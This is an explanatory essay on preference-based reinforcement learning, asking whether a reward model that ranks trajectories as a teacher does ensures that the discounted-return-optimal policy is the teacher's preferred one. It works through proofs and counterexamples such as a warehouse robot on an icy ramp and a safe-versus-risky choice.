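# Does a reward model that ranks trajectories like a teacher guarantee that maximising discounted return yields the teacher's preferred policy?

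## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives for each step of its behaviour. Someone has to specify how to calculate that number, which for many tasks nobody knows how to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it is unclear which function.

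Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from comparisons. A teacher, who may be a person or another program, looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A learning program fits a reward function, called the reward model, to many such choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. The aim is for the agent to behave as the teacher wanted. The question is whether this must happen whenever the reward model ranks behaviour the way the teacher does. The terms need defining first, because the teacher may rank several different kinds of thing and "as the teacher wanted" is ambiguous.

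### A robot at a junction

In an invented example, a warehouse robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches a shelf with a single parcel, scans it for a reward of 1, and then stays there earning 0 forever. If it turns right, it climbs an icy ramp, which earns 0. With probability 4/5 it reaches a depot at the top and scans one parcel at every step from then on, for a reward of 1 each. With probability 1/5 it slides into a ditch and stays there earning 0 forever.

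The junction, the shelf, the depot and the ditch are the *states*. Left and right are *actions* (in the other three states the robot can only carry on). A *transition* is a single step, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. The chances of sliding into the ditch are part of the environment, and the robot cannot change them. The robot controls its *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go left" or "toss a coin". Researchers call this kind of task a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and a Markov reward depends only on the current transition.

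A *trajectory* is a complete course of behaviour from a start state, and a *segment* is a finite stretch of one. The *horizon* is the number of steps in the task, which Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, allow to be finite or infinite. The robot's is infinite, and this causes an immediate difficulty, because a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to infinity. The usual remedy is to discount. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the *return* of a trajectory $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$ is

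$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $R$ is the reward for a transition. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$, so an endless run of 1s has the finite return $1/(1-\gamma)$. (One can also take the long-run average reward per step, but the theory differs between the two criteria, as Colaço Carr and colleagues point out, and the discounted one matters here.)

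At $\gamma = 0.9$, the trajectory that ends at the shelf has a return of 1. The one that reaches the depot has rewards 0, 1, 1, 1, … and a return of 9, and the one that ends in the ditch has a return of 0. Going right therefore has an *expected* return of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, while going left has a certain return of 1. So "always go right" is the *optimal policy*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. If the discount factor is 0.5 instead, the depot trajectory has a return of 1, going right has an expected return of 0.8, and going left becomes optimal. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the optimal policy depends on both the reward function and the discount factor.

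### Learning the reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. Their system runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise the reward model's output. In the second, the system takes pairs of segments from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the clip they prefer, declares a tie, or declines to compare them, in which case the system drops the pair. The third process refits the reward model to all the choices so far.

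Fitting requires a formula that connects rewards to choices. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments, $\hat r$ for the reward model, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ for what the agent observes and does at step $t$. The predicted probability that the teacher picks the first segment is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

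This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the first clip's rewards add up to 3 and the second's to 2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the teacher picks the first. A difference of 3 gives 95%. The probabilities therefore give some information about how strongly the teacher prefers one clip, as well as which one. Each sum is a *partial return*, which includes only the rewards inside the clip, not any that come later.

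The learning program then chooses $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)} \left[ \mu(1) \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2) \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \right],$$

where $\mu$ records the choice: $\mu(1) = 1$ and $\mu(2) = 0$ if the teacher took the first clip, and one half each for a tie. In the 73% case the loss is about 0.31 if the teacher does pick the first clip and about 1.31 if not, so a reward model pays heavily for confident mistakes.

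Training on human comparisons works rather well. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed.

Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function $r$ *generates* a teacher's preferences if, for any two segments of $k$ steps, the teacher prefers the first whenever its rewards under $r$ have the larger sum. When $r$ generates the teacher's preferences, they write, the agent "ought to receive a high total reward according to r". They offer this as a standard for judging the agent's performance, not as a theorem.

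Neither the definition nor the Bradley–Terry formula contains a discount factor. According to a footnote in the paper, this can be read as assuming that the person is indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and discounting explicitly or inferring the person's own discounting from the data would also have been reasonable.

### Short clips and long-run return

The teacher's choices shape an undiscounted sum over a clip, but the agent maximises a discounted sum over behaviour with no fixed end.

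In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the clips that teachers compared covered only a small part of the agent's discounted return. The Atari clips lasted 25 steps, and the discount factor was 0.99. The first 25 steps therefore carry about 22% of the total weight in the return, and the other 78% falls on rewards that come later. In the robotics tasks, the clips ran from 15 to 60 steps with a discount factor of 0.995, so between 74% and 93% of the weight fell beyond the clip's end. Teachers were not supposed to make up for this by looking ahead. The instructions for both sets of tasks asked for the clip in which better things happen, and those for the robots added, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

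The warehouse robot example shows how this might matter. Suppose the teacher judges clips only by the number of parcels, every clip starts at the junction, and the robot reaches the depot whenever it goes right. In one-step clips, left wins by 1 to 0. In two-step clips, the directions tie at 1 each. In three-step clips, right wins by 2 to 1, and its lead grows as clips get longer. The teacher's preference therefore depends on clip length, even though the teacher judges every clip by the same criterion.

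The method may still work, because the teacher will also see clips from inside the depot, the reward model can learn from them that every step there has value, and the reinforcement learning algorithm will add up those rewards. But the comparisons directly establish only which of two short clips is better. A further argument is needed to show that the policy with the highest discounted return is also the one the teacher favours.

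The method has changed little since 2017. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that nearly all recent work assumed that preferences depend only on partial return, and Assmus, Zhang and Ying, in *SP3O*, say much the same of the literature in 2026. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, define the agent's objective as discounted return over an infinite horizon but fit the reward model to undiscounted sums over segments. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, do the same, but a vision-language model (a program that relates images to text) does much of the labelling and people label only doubtful cases. *PrefO2O* (2026) keeps the undiscounted sum and the Bradley–Terry formula, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry reward model with the goal of maximising discounted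 return.

Short segments have practical advantages. Assmus and colleagues point out that hours-long recordings of a self-driving car are hard to compare, and that many yes-or-no answers about short segments yield more information than a few about long ones. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. Assmus and colleagues also link segments to long-run return, but to do so they change the assumption about the teacher, who now adds an estimate of the return that will follow to each segment's discounted sum.

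### What "ranks like the teacher" can mean

A reward model might agree with the teacher about four kinds of object, and it helps to give each kind of agreement a name.

*Fixed-length agreement* means that the reward model ranks every pair of segments of one length, say 25 steps, in the teacher's order. This is what the definition of preferences generated by a reward requires at a single value of $k$. It doesn't determine the rewards uniquely. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both sums in any comparison by 125, so the ranking stays the same. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and shift the model's outputs so that they average zero.

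*All-segment agreement* covers every pair of finite segments, including pairs of unequal length. Adding 5 to the reward at each step can now change the ranking, because a ten-step segment gains 50 and a two-step segment gains 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses comparisons of this kind, with discounting inside each segment.

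*Trajectory agreement* compares the teacher's ranking of complete trajectories from a start state with the reward model's, which orders them by return. The warehouse robot has only three such trajectories, and a teacher who values parcels ranks the depot first, the shelf second and the ditch last.

*Lottery agreement* also requires the reward model and the teacher to agree on lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The reward model orders lotteries by expected return. The teacher has to say whether an 80% chance of the depot and a 20% chance of the ditch is better than the shelf for certain. Ranking the depot above the shelf and the shelf above the ditch doesn't determine the answer, because two teachers could share that ranking and disagree about the gamble.

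Some of these conditions imply others. A single trajectory can be treated as a lottery that gives it probability 1, so agreement on lotteries implies agreement on trajectories. Agreement on all segments likewise implies agreement on segments of any fixed length. The definitions alone do not settle whether agreement on segments implies agreement on infinite trajectories. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) consider only finite horizons, roughly because human labellers only ever rank finite behaviour.

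### What "preferred policy" can mean

In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces exactly one trajectory from a given start, and the preferred policy is the one that produces the top-ranked trajectory. If the ramp were dry, a teacher who ranked the depot highest would want the robot to go right.

This fails when there is ice, because going right is then the only way to get the best trajectory and also the only way to get the worst. One response is to ask for a policy that makes better trajectories more probable. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) describe the field's goal as finding the policy most consistent with the teacher's preferences. For a single preference, they formalise this as maximising the difference in probability between the better and the worse trajectory, but they note that several preferences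 can conflict. Suppose the robot goes right with probability $p$. It then reaches the depot with probability $0.8p$, the shelf with probability $1-p$ and the ditch with probability $0.2p$. The preference for depot over shelf favours $p = 1$, while the preference for shelf over ditch favours $p = 0$. If all three pairwise preferences have equal weight, going right is better, but if "shelf over ditch" has more than twice the weight of each of the others, going left is better. The choice of policy therefore depends on the weights, which the ranking of trajectories does not determine.

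The other meaning compares lotteries directly, without weights. Each policy yields a distribution of trajectories in a given environment, and the preferred policy is the one whose distribution the teacher ranks highest. Colaço Carr and colleagues (2023) define an optimal policy this way, and require its distribution to rank at least as high as any other policy's from every history that can arise in the environment. Their definition does not use reward, so it applies even to a teacher whose preferences no reward function captures.

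### The question stated

Deriving a ranking from a reward is easy. A reward function and a discount factor together rank all trajectories by return and all lotteries by expected return, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) both set out. Determining what behaviour follows from a ranking is harder.

Suppose a reward model $\hat r$ reproduces a teacher's ranking exactly on one of the four kinds of object above, and an agent finds a policy that exactly maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t$. Must that policy be the teacher's preferred one, in whichever of the two senses applies?

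Skalse and colleagues state the question compactly for the case where the teacher's ranking comes from some true reward function $R^*$. Let $f(R)$ be the ranking that a reward function $R$ induces, and $g(R)$ the optimal policy under it. Even unlimited comparisons can only narrow the search to reward functions $R'$ with $f(R') = f(R^*)$. The ranking is therefore enough to determine the optimal policy exactly when $f(R') = f(R^*)$ always implies $g(R') = g(R^*)$. A single pair of reward functions with the same ranking and different optimal policies would refute this implication, and good results on fifteen robotics tasks and Atari games cannot establish it.

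## The view that a matching ranking is enough

Suppose the ramp at the robot's junction is dry, so going right always leads to the depot. Any reward model that gives the depot trajectory the higher return makes going right optimal, whether the two returns are 9 and 1 or 1.1 and 1. If the teacher also ranks the depot first, the robot does what the teacher wanted.

In any deterministic environment, maximising discounted return yields the teacher's preferred policy if the reward model and the teacher rank all complete trajectories alike. This result is the strongest argument for answering yes, and its proof is short.

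### The proof

We assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions, and a known starting state $s_0$. The learned reward for each step lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. We write $\hat G(\xi)$ for the discounted sum of learned rewards along a trajectory $\xi$. Finally, we assume trajectory agreement, meaning that for any two trajectories $\xi$ and $\xi'$ that the agent could follow from $s_0$, the teacher ranks $\xi$ at least as high as $\xi'$ exactly when $\hat G(\xi) \ge \hat G(\xi')$.

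1. A deterministic policy produces exactly one trajectory from $s_0$. The policy fixes the first action, the action fixes the next state, and so on for ever.
2. Among all the trajectories from $s_0$, at least one has the highest learned return.
3. Some deterministic policy produces a trajectory with that return.
4. By trajectory agreement, the teacher ranks every trajectory with that return at least as high as all others.
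5. No policy, randomised or not, has a higher expected learned return. Any policy that equals it produces, with probability 1, a trajectory with the highest return.

On this view, if the reward model ranks trajectories as the teacher does, an agent that maximises expected learned return follows a trajectory at the top of the teacher's ranking, so its policy is the one the teacher prefers.

Step 2 needs an argument because there can be infinitely many endless trajectories, and infinitely many numbers can approach a limit without reaching it. If the robot could pick any whole number $n$ and earn $1 - 1/n$, every choice would earn less than a larger one. Discounting and a finite set of actions together prevent this. Two trajectories that share their first $n$ steps differ in return by at most $2\gamma^n M/(1-\gamma)$, because the shared steps cancel and later rewards are weighted by $\gamma^n$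 or less. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $M = 1$, the bound is 20 at the start and about 0.0005 after 100 steps.

Now let $V$ be the smallest number that no return exceeds. There are finitely many first actions, so at least one of them begins trajectories whose returns come arbitrarily close to $V$. Among the trajectories that begin with that action, some second action has the same property, and repeating this choice at every step builds an infinite trajectory. For every $n$, this trajectory shares its first $n$ steps with trajectories whose returns come arbitrarily close to $V$, so its return is within $2\gamma^n M/(1-\gamma)$ of $V$. That bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the return is exactly $V$.

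(This also means that the teacher's ranking must have a top. A teacher who wants a parcel delivered as late as possible, but hates it never arriving, has no favourite trajectory. No discounted reward of this kind can reproduce that teacher's ranking.)

Step 3 needs justifying because policies usually choose actions by the current state alone, so a deterministic policy can't go round a loop twice and then leave. It never needs to do this to get the best return. With finitely many states, the best trajectory must visit some state $s$ twice, $k$ steps apart. A trajectory's return is the return of its opening part plus the discounted return of the rest, so what follows each visit to $s$ must be the best possible continuation from $s$. Let $v$ be the value of that continuation and $L$ the discounted reward from one trip round the loop. Then $v = L + \gamma^k v$, so $v = L/(1-\gamma^k)$. This is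 also the return from going round the loop for ever, which a deterministic policy of this kind can do.

Randomising can't raise the expected return above that of the best trajectory, because a randomised policy's expected return is an average of the returns of the trajectories it might produce. It can equal the highest return only if all of those trajectories tie for first place. The argument doesn't cover a teacher who values randomness itself, such as one who wants the robot to toss a coin between two equally deserving customers, because a ranking of single trajectories can't express that preference.

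Having several start states doesn't cause trouble either. The agent can see where it starts, so it can maximise the return from each start separately, which also maximises the average over starts. Where trajectories from two starts meet, the best continuation is the same for both. The teacher doesn't have to compare trajectories with different starts, and it is better not to rely on such comparisons. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along an endless trajectory almost all the additions cancel, as Skalse and colleagues show, and the return changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. Shaping therefore preserves every ranking from a single start but can reverse a comparison between two starts.

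Suppose the teacher's ranking comes from a true return $G$, and the learned return is $h(G)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. However much $h$ stretches or shrinks the differences between returns, any trajectory that maximises $G$ also maximises $h(G)$. This holds only when $h$ is applied to the whole return. Distorting the rewards of single steps can change which trajectory is best, even when nothing is random. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 2 and 2 on the first two steps give a return of 3.8, which is higher than the return from a single reward of 3 on the first step. If every reward is squared, the two rewards give 7.6 and the single reward gives 9, so the order reverses.

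### When data suffice for a task

The condition from Skalse and colleagues, that $f(R') = f(R^*)$ must imply $g(R') = g(R^*)$, can be applied to any source of data about the reward, $f$, and any task that uses the reward, $g$. The data are enough for the task if every reward function that fits them gives the same result.

This makes it possible to compare sources of data. For example, the exact return of every trajectory is more informative than the ranking, because one can work out the ranking from the returns but not vice versa. By the same reasoning, the data are enough if someone could compute the result from them alone, without seeing the reward function.

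When transitions are deterministic, the ranking of trajectories determines the optimal policies from $s_0$ without a reward function. They are the policies that produce only top-ranked trajectories, and there may be several because of ties. The ranking also determines what the agent should do after a mistake. If two trajectories share a path to any reachable state and then differ, the shared path contributes equally to both returns, so the ranking of the whole trajectories gives the ranking of their continuations. This method fails when transitions are stochastic, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that ordinal information is then insufficient.

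Even in a deterministic environment, two reward functions that rank trajectories alike can rank policies differently. Suppose the robot can choose between the depot, the shelf and the ditch, whose true returns are 9, 1 and 0 and whose learned returns are 1.1, 1 and 0. Both reward functions rank the three trajectories alike and make going to the depot optimal. But a policy that tosses a coin between the depot and the ditch has an average true return of 4.5, which is better than the shelf's 1, and an average learned return of 0.55, which is worse. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact condition for two reward functions to order all policies alike. In a deterministic environment, they may differ only by a positive scale factor, by potential shaping, and in the rewards for transitions that can't happen. Skalse and colleagues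 think it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, since practical algorithms often fail to find the best one.

The guarantee also depends on the environment in which the teacher compared trajectories. While the ramp is dry, no trajectory can go from the junction into the ditch, so the ranking doesn't limit the learned reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. If an action leads somewhere different after training, a reward function can fit all the data perfectly and still give that action any expected reward.

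### One answer to one prompt

A language model that writes one answer to one prompt comes close to meeting the conditions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. An action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the old text with that token at the end. The answers that people compare start from the same prompt and run to a token that marks the end, so they are complete trajectories. The model usually picks its tokens at random, but that randomness belongs to the policy, and the environment is deterministic.

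*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an even simpler view, in which the whole answer counts as one action with one reward. This fits how developers usually collect the data. In the standard procedure in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people compare pieces of text, and the reward model learns to score a text's quality.

Several parts of the proof become easier in the setting of *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, where writing stops at an end token or a length limit and only the last token earns a reward. The length limit makes the number of possible answers finite, so a best answer exists even without discounting. Rafailov and colleagues note that training on human feedback typically doesn't use a discount factor below 1. With all the reward on the last token, such a factor would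 favour short answers. There are also no loops, because each token makes the text longer. Any consistent ranking of the answers has a matching reward, because we can number the answers from worst to best and use each answer's number as the reward on its last token.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) covers a simple case, mathematical reasoning in which a correct solution earns a fixed positive reward and an incorrect one earns 0. Its method scores each possible next token by the probability of reaching a correct solution if the model chooses all later tokens at random. Always taking the highest-scoring token then produces a correct solution, if there is one. This works because a probability above zero means that a correct continuation exists, and with no randomness in the environment the model can follow it to the end. The size of the reward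 doesn't matter, since the ranking has only two levels, correct and incorrect.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that order is enough for language models. They require only that the learned reward put any two prompt–answer pairs in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency. The learned reward is then a strictly increasing function of the true reward, which they consider sufficient for optimisation. In one of their cases, a model writes several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 lead to the same choice as 2, 3 and 100. Since the exact Bradley–Terry probabilities are then unnecessary, Sun and colleagues also train ordinary classifiers as reward models, and more than 12,000 experimental runs with six language models support the idea.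 *InfAlign* (2024) applies the same principle to the reward itself, replacing each raw score with a calibrated one between 0 and 1 that stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the raw scores.

All of this works for one prompt at a time. A model that could give the best answer to every prompt would have nothing to trade off, like the robot with several start states. But a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that improves its cooking advice might make its legal advice worse. Rankings of answers within each prompt don't determine whether the gain outweighs the loss. Conversations add another difficulty, because the user's replies introduce chance into the environment. Training also usually penalises the model for straying from a reference policy. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization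 with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward with the right order still yields an improvement on the reference policy in that case, which is a weaker guarantee than reaching the best policy.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) fits a reward to a teacher's ratings of trajectories and shows, under its assumptions, that the predicted returns follow the order of the ratings. This meets the premise that the reward model ranks trajectories as the teacher does, at least for those the teacher rated. But ratings usually have only a few levels, so they don't determine the order of trajectories within the top level.

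More often the two rankings agree only in part. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely they agree. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories or lotteries with the ranking produced by a reward function and a discount factor together, so the score applies to that pair. On the dry ramp, for example, the robot's reward function matches a teacher's preference for the depot when $\gamma = 0.9$, but not when $\gamma = 0.4$.

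The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ those that tie only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change it. Potential shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the person compares only items with the same distribution of start states.

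The paper illustrates the coefficient with a self-driving car. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash therefore has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings disagree only on this pair and agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1. If the driver could choose directly among the other three trajectories, the proof would apply and the reward function would be good enough.

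The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, in sessions of about 90 minutes. The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants saw 12 trajectories that they believed a domain expert had ranked by preference, though a program had ranked them by the number of steps without hunger. They then repeatedly picked the better of two reward functions under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient for each as well, and with the coefficient plus a plot of the two rankings.

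A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward function performed better at the actual task. Participants who saw only the reward functions succeeded 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. The success rate rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% with both the coefficient and the plot. The average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.19 with the reward functions alone, 1.96 with the coefficient added, and 1.83 with both. Participants were also faster on average with these aids, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison excludes the time needed to produce the expert's ranking.

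Because 12 trajectories seem a very small sample, the researchers compared the resulting coefficients with those from the full set of 1,200. Across 54 reward functions, the average correlation was 0.83 for 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100.

This is decent evidence that agreement on a few complete trajectories helps to predict which reward function will train the better agent, even when the environment involves some chance. But the choices were fairly easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on one function averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, while agents trained on the other averaged between about 30 and 52 (the optimal policy achieves about 96). A high coefficient also doesn't guarantee the right policy. If a reward function ranked 12 trajectories perfectly except for swapping the top two, it would score 0.97, and an agent free to choose among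 them would still pick the wrong one.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs all of the following:

- Every action has a certain result, as on the dry ramp.
- The teacher judges behaviour by the rewards along it. Someone watching a short clip might instead judge where the behaviour is leading.
- The ranking covers complete trajectories, including endless ones, although people can only watch finite segments.
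- The learned return matches the teacher's ranking at the same discount factor that the agent uses.
- Some reward that depends only on the current transition can reproduce the teacher's ranking in the first place.
- The match has no exceptions, and the agent finds a policy that exactly maximises the learned return.

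## The view that strengths of preference are also needed

The proof that a matching ranking is enough relies on a deterministic policy producing exactly one trajectory. If the ramp is icy again, going right produces a lottery over trajectories instead, and the agent chooses between lotteries by their expected return. Its choice depends on how far apart the returns are, which a ranking of trajectories doesn't specify. On this view, a reward model has to match the strengths of the teacher's preferences as well as their order.

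### A safe action and a risky one

Knox and colleagues prove the point with a task that has only one decision. The safe action always earns 0. The risky action earns a positive reward, $r_{\text{win}}$, with probability 1/2 and −10 otherwise. Nothing after the first step earns any reward, so the three possible trajectories have returns of $r_{\text{win}}$, 0 and −10 at any discount factor. The expected return of the risky action is

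$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r_{\text{win}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-10) = \frac{r_{\text{win}} - 10}{2}.$$

Suppose the true winning reward is 11 but the reward model has learned 9. Both reward functions rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last. But the risky action is worth +0.5 under the true reward and −0.5 under the learned one, so the agent plays safe when it should take the risk. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because if the teacher never makes a mistake, any positive winning reward fits every comparison equally well.

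The loss here is half a point, but it has no upper limit. If the true reward for winning were 1,000, the risky action would be worth 495. A reward model that had learned a reward of 9 for winning would still rank all three trajectories correctly, and the agent would still reject the risky action.

In a deterministic environment, applying a strictly increasing function $h$ to the whole return $G$ doesn't change which policy is optimal. But here $h$ turns 11 into 9 and leaves 0 and −10 unchanged, and this changes the optimal policy because the agent maximises the average of $h(G)$, and the policy with the highest average of $h(G)$ need not have the highest average of $G$. The order of averages is guaranteed to stay the same only if $h(G) = aG + b$ with $a$ positive.

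A ranking still settles some choices that involve chance. If the risky action led either to the win or to the safe outcome, it would be the better choice for any positive winning reward. More generally, one lottery is at least as good as another under every reward that fits the ranking if, for each outcome, it is at least as likely to give a result that good or better. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. When neither lottery dominates, as on the icy ramp, some rewards that fit the ranking favour one lottery and some favour the other.

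### Expected utility

The distinction between order and strength is much older than reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues trace their counterexample to the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Their theorem concerns someone who compares lotteries and meets four conditions:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
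- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, preserves the preference.

For such a person, one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The ratio of the utility gap between winning and playing safe to the gap between playing safe and losing is therefore fixed.

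The teacher's attitude to gambles determines that ratio. With utilities of 11, 0 and −10, the teacher is indifferent between the safe outcome and the gamble when the probability of winning is 10/21, or about 48%. With 9 in place of 11, that probability is 10/19, or about 53%. An even chance lies between the two, so the optimal action changes.

Skalse and colleagues apply this theory to discounted return. For three kinds of data, they ask how much the reward function could vary without changing the data, even if the data were unlimited.

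If the teacher compares lotteries over complete trajectories by expected return, only three kinds of change to the reward function preserve those comparisons (their Theorem 3.12): multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changing the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach, and applying potential shaping that gives every start state the same potential. None of these affects which policies are optimal from the start states.

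If the teacher compares single trajectories but makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula (Theorem 3.9), the possible changes to the rewards are the same, except that one can no longer rescale them, because the error rates determine their scale.

If the teacher ranks single trajectories without mistakes (Theorem 3.11), all three kinds of change leave the data the same, but the theorem does not rule out others. Changing 11 to 9 in the counterexample is one of these others, because rescaling and shaping keep the ratio of the two gaps at 11 to 10, while the learned reward makes it 9 to 10.

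Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of the data sources they study contain enough information to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because the environment may be stochastic.

Trading off performance between prompts is a version of the same problem, because a language model doesn't choose which prompts it receives. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model if it learns only which of two answers to a prompt is better. Suppose one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another. Two developers could agree about every answer but disagree about which prompt matters more. The algorithm would receive the same data from both developers and choose the same model, so one of them would get the wrong model. In the paper's example, correcting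 a dangerous medical answer is worth 100, while improving the style of two other answers is worth 0.2 each, yet counting wins favours the stylish model by two to one. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) likewise separates the kind of data from the amount, by asking what an algorithm could achieve with unlimited, noise-free comparisons.

So the objection succeeds against trajectory agreement, and any reply has to find cardinal information somewhere.

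### Measuring strength by the teacher's mistakes

Real teachers are inconsistent, which turns out to be useful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the teacher picks the first trajectory with probability $P$, then

$$G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2) = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The right-hand side is the log odds of the choice. With enough repeated comparisons, one could measure every gap and then calculate the expected return of any policy. A teacher who sometimes errs can therefore provide more information than one who never errs.

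This works in principle for the safe and risky actions, but it takes a very large number of comparisons. If winning is worth 9 more than playing safe, the teacher picks the worse trajectory about once in 8,100 comparisons, and if it is worth 11 more, about once in 60,000. After 10,000 comparisons of this one pair, the chance of having seen no mistakes would be 29% with a gap of 9 and 85% with a gap of 11, so seeing none would be only weak evidence for the larger gap. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), which also assumes a Bradley–Terry teacher, refers in its title to this exponential growth in the number of comparisons needed as rewards get larger.

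Intermediate outcomes would make the large gap much easier to estimate. Suppose other trajectories had returns of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The teacher would prefer the worse of two trajectories whose returns differ by 2 about 12% of the time. That error rate is easy to measure, and the small gaps estimated this way can be added to give the large one. With 100 comparisons of each neighbouring pair, about 600 in all, the estimate of the full gap of 11 would have a standard error of about 0.7. The counterexample is hard for this method partly because it has only three outcomes.

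The formula is a more serious worry. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result for noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal strengths of preference in this way. Suppose a teacher mislabels one comparison in 100 through inattention and is otherwise always right. The formula converts that error rate into a gap of 4.6 for every pair, whether the true gap is 9, 11 or 1,000.

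Smoother errors can mislead too. Suppose the robot's teacher values the depot 4 more than the shelf and the shelf 12 more than the ditch. Going right, with its 4/5 chance of the depot, is then worth 0.8 more than going left. If the teacher picks the better outcome with probability 0.5 plus 0.04 times the gap in value, the teacher picks the depot over the shelf 66% of the time and the shelf over the ditch 98% of the time. A learner that applied the Bradley–Terry formula to those two pairs would infer gaps of 0.66 and 3.89. It would then calculate that going right is worth 0.25 less than going left, so the robot would go left.

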